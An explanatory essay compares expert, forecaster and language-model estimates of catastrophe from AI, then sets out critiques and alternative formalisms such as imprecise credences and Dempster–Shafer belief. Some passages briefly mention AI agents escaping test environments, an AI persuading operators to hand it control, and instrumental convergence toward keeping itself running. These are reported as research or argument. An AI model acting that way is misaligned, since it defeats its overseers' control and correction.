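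Of the same researchers, 34% wanted faster AI progress over the next five years, 34% wanted slower progress and 29% wanted the current pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Opinion may have shifted, but the surveys asked different questions.

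### The persuasion tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to collect more considered forecasts than surveys do. For months, 169 people made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and tried to change each other's minds. Some were AI experts, and others were *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting things like elections and wars.

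The AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, as The Irish Times reported. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also give the spread within each group in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the 2024 original of the essay with "(still)" in its title. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more and a quarter said 0.25% or less, while three quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. The two groups' estimates hardly converged, although the organisers paid people for persuading others.

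Forecasters can't be rewarded after the event for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards them for predicting one another's forecasts. This should work if careful thought brings people closer to the truth, because forecasters can then best predict what other careful people will say by thinking carefully themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it works for extinction by AI, because more thought may not bring anyone closer to the truth. They add that future participants could start from the published medians, and the resulting agreement would look like progress.

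### Smaller disasters and nearer dates

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. The median was 10% if progress is rapid and AI by 2030 matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

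The expert's overall estimate would be an average of these two numbers, weighted by how likely each future is. Someone who gave the rapid future a 30% chance and the slow one 70%, ignoring anything in between, would get 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%, or 4.4%.

Superforecasters generally think AI is likely to cause serious harm. The panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the general public 35%.

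*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks, from false information to AI systems with dangerous capabilities. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the worst level, "catastrophic", if governments and companies carried on as they were. Dangerous capabilities had the highest chance, at 21.5%. The experts thought cost-effective precautions would lower that to 12%, but would still leave all 24 risks with at least a 5% chance of catastrophic harm.

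These percentages look far higher than the institute's. For 2030, its median expert gave an AI catastrophe a 0.08% chance if progress was slow and 1% if it was rapid. The estimates define catastrophe differently, though. A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, whereas the Delphi study counted a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion, or comparable damage to things like democracy. The study's own thresholds don't match each other either, because treating $100 billion as equal to a million lives values a life at $100,000, roughly a hundredth of what American regulators usually assume.

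Adding the 24 probabilities together also doesn't give the chance of at least one catastrophe. If each were 5%, the total would be 120%. Saeri and colleagues warn that the outcomes are probably correlated and that they never asked for the combined probability.

### Asking the models

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' general question, five times each at every setting (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of the 1,321 researchers in the 2023 survey. When asked to pick the most likely cause from a list of four, the models chose loss of control in 88% of answers.

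This agreement is weak evidence about the risk because the models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, which probably included the surveys themselves. Of the models' explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Developers also train models in how to answer sensitive questions. Kauk therefore doubts that the answers are independent judgments, and he warns that people who consult the models may wrongly believe that human experts agree.

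The more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, a result that is harder to explain as an average of what people have written. The typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Kauk thinks the better models may have better information about what AI can do, but his data don't show this, and those models might equally have absorbed more of the published debate. Longer reasoning hardly changed the models' best estimates, though it raised the upper end of their ranges.

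| Source | Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Portfolio, on AI Impacts' next survey | AI researchers, 2024 | The same | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Persuasion tournament | AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Persuasion tournament | Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
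| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts, 2026 | Over 10% of people killed within five years | 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Saeri and colleagues | AI risk experts, 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion lost or similar | 2030 | Mean 21.5% for the highest of 24 risks |
| Kauk | 241 language models, 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 10% |

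The last column lists 10% three times, for two different outcomes. One estimate is conditional on rapid progress, and another probably repeats human opinion, so these are not three independent estimates that agree.

### What moves the answers

The wording of a question can move even a fairly dry forecast by decades. In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which there was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead, the year was 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the dates ought to be close. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions an even larger gap, of 69 years, in the 2023 survey. Given how much wording can matter, the difference between a 5% and a 10% chance of extinction is not very meaningful.

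Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking about extinction promotes the idea. A study that Portfolio describes offers some support for this. When more than 4,000 AI researchers answered an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk. But that result doesn't contradict the surveys, because a researcher can assign some probability to extinction and still worry more about something else.

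Estimates also depend on what people assume governments will do. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Most surveys set no such condition. A commenter on Hanania's article pointed out that some optimists must be expecting governments to step in. Suppose Dana puts the risk at 2% because she is confident of regulation, but would put it at 20% without any. A politician who quotes her 2% as a reason not to regulate has misunderstood her estimate.

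Estimates also depend on who answers. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke about the book at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports polls of the audience before and after the talk. The polls used AI Impacts' question, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies go largely unimpeded. Before the talk, the median answer of the 89 people who completed both polls was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' 5% in 2023. Some of the gap may come from the instruction. The poll also offered seven ranges, with "under 5%" at the bottom and 40–60% in the middle, and people who had no idea could have picked the middle one. But the obvious explanation is that a talk about this book draws people who are already worried.

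The same problem could affect any survey with a low response rate. If one in ten invited researchers replies, and half of those give an estimate of at least 10%, we know that only about 5% of those invited hold that view. The true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. Grace and colleagues checked for this in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates, which makes an extreme bias less likely, but they couldn't check the opinions of people who didn't reply.

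The bias could go either way. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and that worried people are drawn to forecasting. Kestin and Soares point out that choosing a career in AI could also make people underrate its dangers. Portfolio adds that the December 2024 survey probably underrepresented staff at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to.

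Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least concerned about AI risk were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Of all respondents, 63% had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to keep itself running. Field concludes that advocates of AI safety should begin by explaining such concepts.

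That may be right, but people may read about AI safety because they are already worried. About a tenth of Field's sample were safety researchers, most of them from an AI safety fellowship programme. The most concerned experts also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so either side's views could be attributed to ignorance. In the Harvard audience, people who had heard more of the arguments did not start with higher estimates.

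Newcomers and experts responded differently to the talk. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The median for the whole audience rose to the 60–80% range after about an hour. Perhaps the newcomers learned something true that the experts already knew, or perhaps they had not yet heard the best objections. The poll results fit either explanation, and in both cases estimates that moved so far in an hour had little basis.

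Finally, disagreements about the risk may reflect people's broader outlook. The experts in Field's study fell into two camps, seeing AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. Those who thought future AI would have no goals of its own also tended to think that people could always switch it off and that the catastrophic risks were overstated. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a follow-up to the persuasion tournament traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. If so, two people could share all their evidence about AI and still disagree because only one of them expects societies to adapt to most shocks.

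### What the tournament's record shows

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared them with the forecasts. The experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, and both groups had underestimated AI progress.

The superforecasters did not outperform the subject experts on these 38 questions, which weakens one common reason for preferring the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%. Before this check, Narayanan and Kapoor had written that if they had to rely on either group, they would choose the forecasting specialists, because earlier research had found that forecasting specialists outperform subject experts.

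But rough parity doesn't support the experts' 3% or a figure in between either. The 38 questions covered only the next three years, and many people can judge how fast a technology is improving without knowing whether it will one day kill everyone. The underestimates of progress are more suggestive. The institute's 2026 panel thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress, so people who expected slow progress in 2022 might give higher figures today. However, the factor of five is also a judgment by the same sort of panel.

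If humanity survives to 2100, that will be almost no evidence about whether the superforecasters or the experts had the better estimate. The superforecasters gave survival a probability of 99.62% and the experts 97%, a ratio of 1.03.

In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes the broader objection that scientific claims must be falsifiable and the predictions of doom are not. This is fair to the extent that surviving the decade wouldn't refute a 10% chance of extinction within a decade. A dry day doesn't refute a 10% chance of rain either, but a weather forecaster can be tested on a hundred such days, and people who predict extinction can't be tested in a comparable way.

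### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways: by pointing to similar past cases, deriving the number from a theory, or having a good enough record that people trust her judgment.

Past cases can't supply a probability for AI risk because AI has no convincing reference class. To show how a theory can supply one instead, Narayanan and Kapoor borrow a story in which Sherlock Holmes announces a two-thirds chance of catching a burglar. Holmes has worked out that the burglar is looking for a jewel hidden in one of six plaster busts, so the only uncertainty is which bust holds it. There is no such theory for AI. The tournament's participants mostly explained their forecasts of disaster with stories that anyone might tell, such as that an AI might persuade its operators to give it control,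 or might leave humans alone because there are more resources in space.

The remaining option is to rely on the forecaster's record, which Narayanan and Kapoor examine with a thought experiment. Two forecasters, F and G, each forecast a large number of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. They generously assume that both forecasters always know the true probability. F reports it exactly. G does the same, except that she never goes below 1%, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor then ask how many forecasts we would need to be 95% sure that F would come out ahead.

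A common way to score forecasters is to take the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. G's habit makes a difference only for events whose true probability is below 1%. These make up one event in a hundred, and on them the habit lowers her score by about a hundredth of a point. Her average disadvantage is therefore around 0.01 × 0.01, or a ten-thousandth of a point per forecast. Luck moves each score by about a third of a point. Its effect on the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so after ten million forecasts it is still about as large as F's advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart. With another common scoring rule, it would take about a trillion.

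The example shows that a forecaster can wildly exaggerate small risks and still have an excellent overall record. But such exaggeration can be detected, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor conclude. Their huge number depends on F and G forecasting different events, so that luck affects each of them separately, and on mixing the rare events with ordinary ones. If both forecast the *same* events, all with true probabilities spread evenly below 1%, F would usually be ahead after about a thousand. Checking G alone is even easier. If she gave 300 unrelated events a 1% chance each and none of them happens, the rule of three suggests that she was exaggerating.

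Narayanan and Kapoor's other argument about track records is stronger. They rightly point out that a good record on one kind of event doesn't show skill at predicting a very different kind. If someone with a superb record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe her. Similarly, three hundred events to which G gave a 1% chance might include shipwrecks and surprise resignations. Showing that she exaggerates the chance of those wouldn't tell us whether she exaggerates the chance of extinction by AI. The tournament's record gives no reason to think otherwise.

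They also argue that scoring encourages people to give high estimates. A forecaster who gives zero to something that then happens receives an infinitely bad score, so someone with a wide range of estimates does better to report a number towards the top of it. But they concede in a footnote that the best number to report is the mean of the range. For a risk that is probably tiny but possibly large, the mean is well above the median, and a forecaster who reports it is not exaggerating the risk.

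They also argue that governments owe an explanation to people whose freedom they restrict, because a liberal democracy shouldn't impose such limits on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". A survey median of 10% is hardly such an explanation. They support forecasting things that can be checked, such as AI's effects on jobs, and don't object in principle to probabilities for unique events, but they think these particular probabilities have too little support.

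### Replies

One reply is that refusing to use numbers doesn't remove the guesswork. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to *increase* existential risk. A reader commented under their essay that this prediction is also a forecast about AI and extinction, with no better reference class or theory behind it than the forecasts they criticise. The reader accepted that the estimates are unreliable, but didn't see why this should favour leaving AI unrestricted over restricting it.

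The reply refutes that one claim but doesn't show that the estimates are reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor also have a separate reason for their default, which is that anyone who wants to limit freedom must justify it. They decline to discuss why forecasters might *underestimate* the risk, on the ground that nobody is using low estimates to restrict anyone.

But people who are exposed to a danger also have a claim to an explanation. If a factory owner wants to store explosives next to a school, the parents don't have to prove that they will blow up before asking the owner to show that they won't. Drug companies likewise have to provide evidence that a new medicine is safe before they can sell it. A reasonable person can reject both the belief that AI has a 10% chance of killing her and the belief that the chance is negligible. The principle of public justification doesn't determine which of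 these beliefs a government should act on when both are controversial. The answer depends on whether building advanced AI is more like publishing a book, which people may do without asking, or more like storing explosives, and this is one of the things the two sides disagree about.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger argument when they say that a percentage alone can't justify coercion. Even a government that took the danger very seriously would need to give the public its reasons, such as test results or the behavior of AI agents that have already broken out of their test environments. People could examine and dispute those reasons, which they can hardly do with a median estimate.

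The most practical defence of numerical estimates is that they reveal disagreements that words would hide. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example, though they use it to argue the opposite. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her probability of doom was *only* 15%. They take this as a sign that people translate vague feelings into numbers and back again, so the numbers achieve nothing. But if Khan had simply called herself an optimist, nobody would have noticed anything odd. Because she gave a number, Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that it was about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies that they would reserve "techno-optimist" for people whose estimate is around 0.015% or lower.

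An estimate can be badly wrong about the risk and still show what somebody believes. As evidence of belief, the surveys show that many AI researchers don't regard extinction as a remote possibility and that they disagree enormously about how likely it is. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore surveys that present only aggregate figures. That seems excessive for a politician who wants to know whether concern is confined to a few activists, but it is good advice for an economist about to enter 10% into a cost-benefit calculation.

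How much the unreliability matters depends on the decision. Another of Hanania's readers thought that a 2% chance of human extinction and a 17% chance called for much the same policies, because both are far too high. Someone who agrees doesn't need to know which figure is right. But the lower quarter of the superforecasters gave figures so close to zero that Narayanan and Kapoor couldn't tell them from zero on the tournament's graph, and the same policies might look absurd at that level.

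Narayanan and Kapoor advise choosing policies that suit a range of estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. The reader who complained about their forecast liked this idea, and asked whether the policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk turned out to be high.

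## When one number is not enough

A policy that suits a range of estimates appeals to people who can't settle on one number. But many economists and philosophers hold that a rational person assigns a single probability to every event, and that her choices reveal it. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg challenged this view with a puzzle about urns.

One urn contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A second contains exactly 50 of each. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Most people prefer to draw from the second urn when they have to bet on red, and also when they have to bet on black. If these choices revealed the probabilities people believe in, they would have to think that both red and black are less likely in the first urn than in the second. Both can't be, because the two probabilities must add up to 100% in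 each urn.

In another version there is one urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. They would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they were maximising their chance of winning, these choices would mean

P(red) > P(black)

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

P(yellow) cancels out of the second line, leaving P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first. Both preferred bets have known odds, 1 in 3 for red and 2 in 3 for "black or yellow".

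The choices break a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage called the *sure-thing principle*. If two bets pay the same amount when yellow comes up, that amount shouldn't affect which bet you prefer. Savage had proved that anyone who obeys this principle and a few others acts as if she had exact probabilities for everything.

### Is it a mistake?

Ellsberg pointed out the contradiction to people and let them reconsider. Many stuck to their choices, including Savage himself. These conversations were informal, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports that many later experiments found the same pattern, though some suggest it is rarer than usually assumed.

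One argument against paying extra for the second urn is that, if you may choose your colour, you can toss a coin to decide between red and black. That gives you a 50% chance of winning from the first urn, whatever is in it. Ellsberg's questions ruled out the coin toss by never letting people choose both the colour and the urn.

Suspicion could also explain the pattern. In everyday life, a stranger who offers you a bet on red may well know that the urn is mostly black. Someone who avoids the first urn for this reason can have ordinary probabilities, but she is answering a different question from the one Ellsberg asked.

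Ellsberg imagined a follower of Savage losing patience with people who worry about the worst case. The follower argues that their best estimate already includes the worst case, weighted by its probability, so they should stop adjusting the estimate and use it. Ellsberg imagined one of them replying that she might back her best guess "if we were betting with pennies", but when the stakes are high, she also wants to know how badly she could do if the guess is wrong. Ellsberg declined to say whether such people are foolish, and admitted that he was one of them.

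Ellsberg used the word *ambiguity* for what bothers people about unknown odds. Ambiguity is high when information is scarce, unreliable or conflicting, and the evidence about AGI is all three. But disliking ambiguity doesn't clearly favour caution about AGI. Ellsberg noticed that people who dislike it tend to prefer familiar courses of action, even risky ones, to new ones, and people can disagree about whether the unfamiliar step is building AGI or giving a government the power to stop it.

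### Credences that cover a range

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Adam Elga (2010) describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? You have no statistics on such bags, and no symmetry to reason from as you would with a coin, so it seems odd to insist that the right answer is 54%, or 18%.

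An *imprecise probability* replaces the single number with a set of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each have exact credences and together represent one person's state of mind. If a stranger is pulling odd objects from a bag, that person's credence that the next one will be toothpaste might run from 10% to 80%. In Ellsberg's urn, a third of the balls are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Every committee member gives red 1/3, but they give black anything from 0 to 2/3. The set contains more information than the separate ranges for black and yellow, because each member's probabilities for the two add up to 2/3.

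People who defend imprecise credences say that thin evidence doesn't justify a sharp number. You might give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin that has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses and to a bent coin that nobody has tossed, but you have far more evidence about the first coin. A committee can show this difference if its members all give 50% for the first coin but different numbers for the second.

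Precise credences can also show this through how easily they change. By Laplace's rule of succession, one more head raises the first coin's probability of heads from 50% to 50.5%, while a first head raises the bent coin's from 50% to 67%. But this doesn't explain why anyone would prefer to bet on the first coin *now*, while both are at 50%.

Imprecision also arises when people know the probability of each event but not how the events are related. If four safeguards on an AI system each have a 50% chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is 6.25% if the failures are independent. If nobody knows how the failures are related, the chance could be anything from 0 to 50%, and anyone who picks one number in that range is assuming something about the safeguards without evidence.

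### What goes wrong with ranges

A range of probabilities can be too wide for evidence to narrow. Suppose Ben's credence that a coin has two heads covers everything from 0 to 100%, and he then sees 20 heads in a row. A starting value of 0 stays at 0, a starting value of 100% stays at 100%, and the values between them still fill the gap, so his range hasn't changed. If it had been 1% to 99%, its lowest value would now be above 99.99%. Someone who says that the chance of an AI catastrophe could be anything from 0 to 100% has the same problem as Ben. To learn from evidence, she has to exclude some values at the start, which takes the kind of judgment she was trying to avoid.

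Evidence can also make a credence *less* precise. In a puzzle by the philosopher Roger White, a friend takes a statement you know nothing about and writes it on one side of a fair coin and its opposite on the other, with the true one on the heads side. She paints over the heads and tails markings, tosses the coin and shows you the side that landed face up. Before you looked, your credence in heads was exactly 50%. Now you know the coin landed heads only if the statement you can see is true. Your credence in that statement covers everything from 0 to 100%, so your credence in heads must too. The same would have happened whichever side you saw, so you could have predicted that looking would leave you with no idea. Defenders of imprecise credences reply that every committee member responded correctly to the evidence, and that their disagreement about the statement now extends to the coin.

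Elga's own objection is about money. Somebody offers you two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one straight after the other, and tells you about both in advance:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both | Win $5 | Win $5 |

Bet A is worth taking if the chance of rain is below 60%, and Bet B if it is above 40%, so anyone with a precise credence will take at least one of them. But suppose your credence runs from 10% to 80%. The expected value of Bet A then ranges from a $5 loss to a $12.50 gain, and that of Bet B from a $7.50 loss to a $10 gain. It seems reasonable to turn down A, and then just as reasonable to turn down B, but by turning down both you pass up a certain $5.

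You could avoid this by always betting at the midpoint of your range, which is 45%. But Elga points out that you would then have a precise price for every bet, even though your evidence is too thin to support a precise credence. You could instead narrow your range to 60–80% after turning down A, which would make B attractive. But under that rule, a person could become confident of rain by putting on a poncho.

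A more sensible plan is to remember that you turned down Bet A and then accept Bet B. Elga objects that if you care only about money, Bet B offers you the same prospects whether or not anyone offered you Bet A. He can't see why refusing B should be irrational in one case and fine in the other.

Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also note that the same reasoning would prove that any two goods can be ranked. For example, suppose Tom can't choose between a job in Paris and a job in Rome, and a $1,000 bonus wouldn't settle it. He might give up Paris with the bonus for Rome, and later give up Rome for Paris without the bonus. Each swap seems reasonable, but together they lose him $1,000. This shows that Tom should keep track of what he has given up, but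 it hardly shows that he had a precise ranking of the two cities all along.

Chandler also replies to the objection in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. Chandler and others found a rule for imprecise credences that does forbid turning down both bets. Elga acknowledged this in a correction, though Bradley and Steele think the rule gives strange advice in other cases. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that the objection fails if we treat imprecise credences as a case of vagueness.

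Elga's argument is still a useful warning to anyone making a series of decisions. A government could reject one policy because AGI might be dangerous and another because it might be safe, even though adopting both would have left the country better off either way. But it doesn't follow that the government's evidence supports a single precise probability.

The dispute matters in practice because, if a person's range of credences is wide enough, then for every policy, whether it is expected to do more good than harm may depend on which credence in the range is used. The Effective Altruism Forum post *subjective probabilities should be sharp* sides with Elga and therefore dismisses an argument that impartial altruists have no grounds for preferring one action to another.

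### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) recommends a different way to represent ignorance, taken from *Dempster–Shafer theory*, which is named after the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer.

Suppose you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, so your *belief* in rolling a star is 1/6. At least two faces don't have one, so at most four do, and the *plausibility* of rolling a star is 4/6. Belief measures the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is one minus the evidence against it.

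Lohn writes this as a triplet [C, N, I]. For an AI catastrophe, C is certainty that it will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to one. Belief is C and plausibility is C + I. The triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

An imprecise probability for the die would also run from 1/6 to 4/6. The theories differ more when you combine evidence from several sources. Lohn illustrates this with characters from the board game Cluedo. Mrs Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. You then have an 80% belief that he is guilty but no belief that he is innocent, because if she is unreliable, her accusation isn't evidence either way. Then Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. If there was only one murderer, they can't both be reliable. The chance that only Mrs Peacock is reliable is 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%, the chance that only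 Miss Scarlett is reliable is 15%, and the chance that neither is reliable is 5%.

The other 60% is conflict. *Dempster's rule* throws it out and scales up the rest, which gives a 50% belief that Mustard did it. *Yager's rule* counts it as ignorance, which leaves the belief at 20%.

Lohn then imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% confident that AI will cause a catastrophe. To combine their estimates, an analyst must first decide what the remaining 85% and 80% represent. If they represent ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe, and the combined belief is one minus the chance that both are ignorant, or 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.32.

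If we read the remainders as certainty that there won't be a catastrophe, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule leaves the belief in catastrophe at 0.03, while Dempster's rule divides it by 0.71, the total weight on which the experts agree, to get 0.042. Lohn also considers an analyst who reads the remainders this way but thinks each expert is only 30% reliable, and so counts 70% of each opinion as ignorance.

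| Reading of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty, but experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty, but experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

Dempster's rule combines expert estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%, which is lower than either. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer if both experts started at 50% and then found separate evidence that lowered their credence, because two independent reasons for doubt are stronger than one. But if both started at 1% and found separate evidence that raised their credence to 15% and 20%, Bayes' theorem gives about 81%. Nobody can tell from the two percentages alone which calculation is right.

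All these rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If they have read the same articles and drawn different conclusions, Lohn recommends a kind of averaging called logarithmic pooling. For the experts who are 30% reliable, it gives a belief of 0.052, between their individual beliefs of 0.045 and 0.06.

### How well the triplets work

To compare a triplet with an ordinary estimate, or to use it in an expected-value calculation, somebody has to turn it back into one probability. Lohn does this by ignoring the ignorance:

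*p* = C ÷ (C + N)

For the die, this gives 1/3, the fraction of the faces you have seen that have a star. If you instead assume that each unseen face has a 1/2 chance of having a star, the expected number of stars on the die is 2.5, and the chance of rolling one is 2.5/6, or 5/12. Laplace's rule gives each unseen face a 2/5 chance of having a star, which makes the chance of rolling one about 37%. You can't determine from the triplet which of these estimates to use.

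The answers are fairly close for the die, but they can be far apart when there is more ignorance. Lohn's formula turns the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] into a 25% chance of catastrophe, while splitting the ignorance evenly gives almost 50%. The formula also fails when there is no evidence on one side. If the first expert's remainder is ignorance, the triplet is [0.15, 0, 0.85], and the formula gives a 100% chance of catastrophe. With no evidence on either side, the formula requires dividing zero by zero.

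This affects the brief's comparison of two groups' forecasts. Lohn cites a study in which a "concerned" group put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% and a group of "skeptics" put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. He shows both groups could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and differ only in how much evidence they see against it and how ignorant they think they are. The skeptics' triplet could be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. But if we split the ignorance evenly between belief and disbelief, the same triplets give 25% for the skeptics and 50% for the concerned group, which is only a twofold difference.

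Lohn says only that it is mathematically possible for the groups to have shared a belief, and their comments suggest that they did not. The concerned group found it significant that more intelligent species had driven others extinct, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which may mean that the two groups handled ignorance differently.

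Plausibility can also mislead. A claim can have a plausibility near 100% just because nobody has evidence against it. Lohn expects high ignorance about AI to produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" that could encourage more aggressive policies. A government that acted on plausibility alone would be repeating the argument from a non-zero chance, which equally supports banning AGI and racing to build it.

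The inputs are still judgments. Lohn admits that belief and plausibility, like probability, are attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that forecasters have had less practice at estimating them. But it may be easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether her claim is true.

His practical advice, which doesn't depend on the arithmetic, is that policymakers should keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong it is that it won't. An expert who says "10%, and I have almost no evidence either way" has told them much more than one who just says "10%".

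### When the mean is enough

A Bayesian can agree that some estimates have better evidence behind them and still insist on a single number when deciding how to act. Suppose Priya has studied a risk for years and is confident that it is 5%. Quentin thinks it is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, depending on an unanswered question about AI training, so his average is also 5%. If a precaution would remove the risk but sacrifice 3% of the value that a catastrophe would destroy, both should take it by expected value, which depends only on the average probability.

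But Priya and Quentin should act differently before they choose. Research that established the risk would be useless to Priya, but Quentin could use it to take the precaution only if the risk was 9%. He should also be more willing to revise his estimate. A test result that was twice as likely if the risk was 9% would raise his estimate from 5% to 6.3% but leave Priya's unchanged.

Quentin has a precise credence of 50% in each possibility, so none of this requires imprecise credences. A Bayesian in his position can use the average to make the choice and the spread to decide how much research to do. Sets of probabilities are for people who can't assign weights to the two possibilities, or who would be making the weights up. These people need a decision rule that works without an average.

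Sets also help when the 1% and the 9% are different people's estimates. Suppose half of a parliament puts the risk at 1% and the other half at 9%. The average, 5%, favours the precaution, but half the members think it costs three times what it is worth, and averaging gives them no reason to change their minds. Averaging can even produce an opinion that every member rejects. Suppose they all think two safeguards would fail independently, but half of them give each safeguard a 1/3 chance of failing and the other half say 2/3. The average probability is 1/2 that a given safeguard fails and 5/18 that both do. If the failures were independent, the probability that both fail would be 1/4, so under the averaged opinion the failures are linked.

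Keeping the range lets the members see what they can agree on. A precaution that costs 0.5% of what a catastrophe would destroy would be worth taking whether the probability is 1% or 9%, so they could adopt it without settling who is right. For the one that costs 3%, they would have to persuade each other or take a vote.

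## Expected value and very small probabilities

The divided parliament could agree on the cheaper precaution because 1% and 9% were both above the probability at which it paid for itself. To find this *break-even probability*, let *L* be the loss from a catastrophe, *p* its probability without the precaution, and *r* the fraction of the risk that the precaution removes. The precaution lowers the expected loss from *pL* to (1 − *r*)*pL*, which saves *rpL*. If it costs *C*, it is worth buying by expected value when *rpL* is greater than *C*, or

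*p* > *C*/(*rL*)

### A $100 billion precaution

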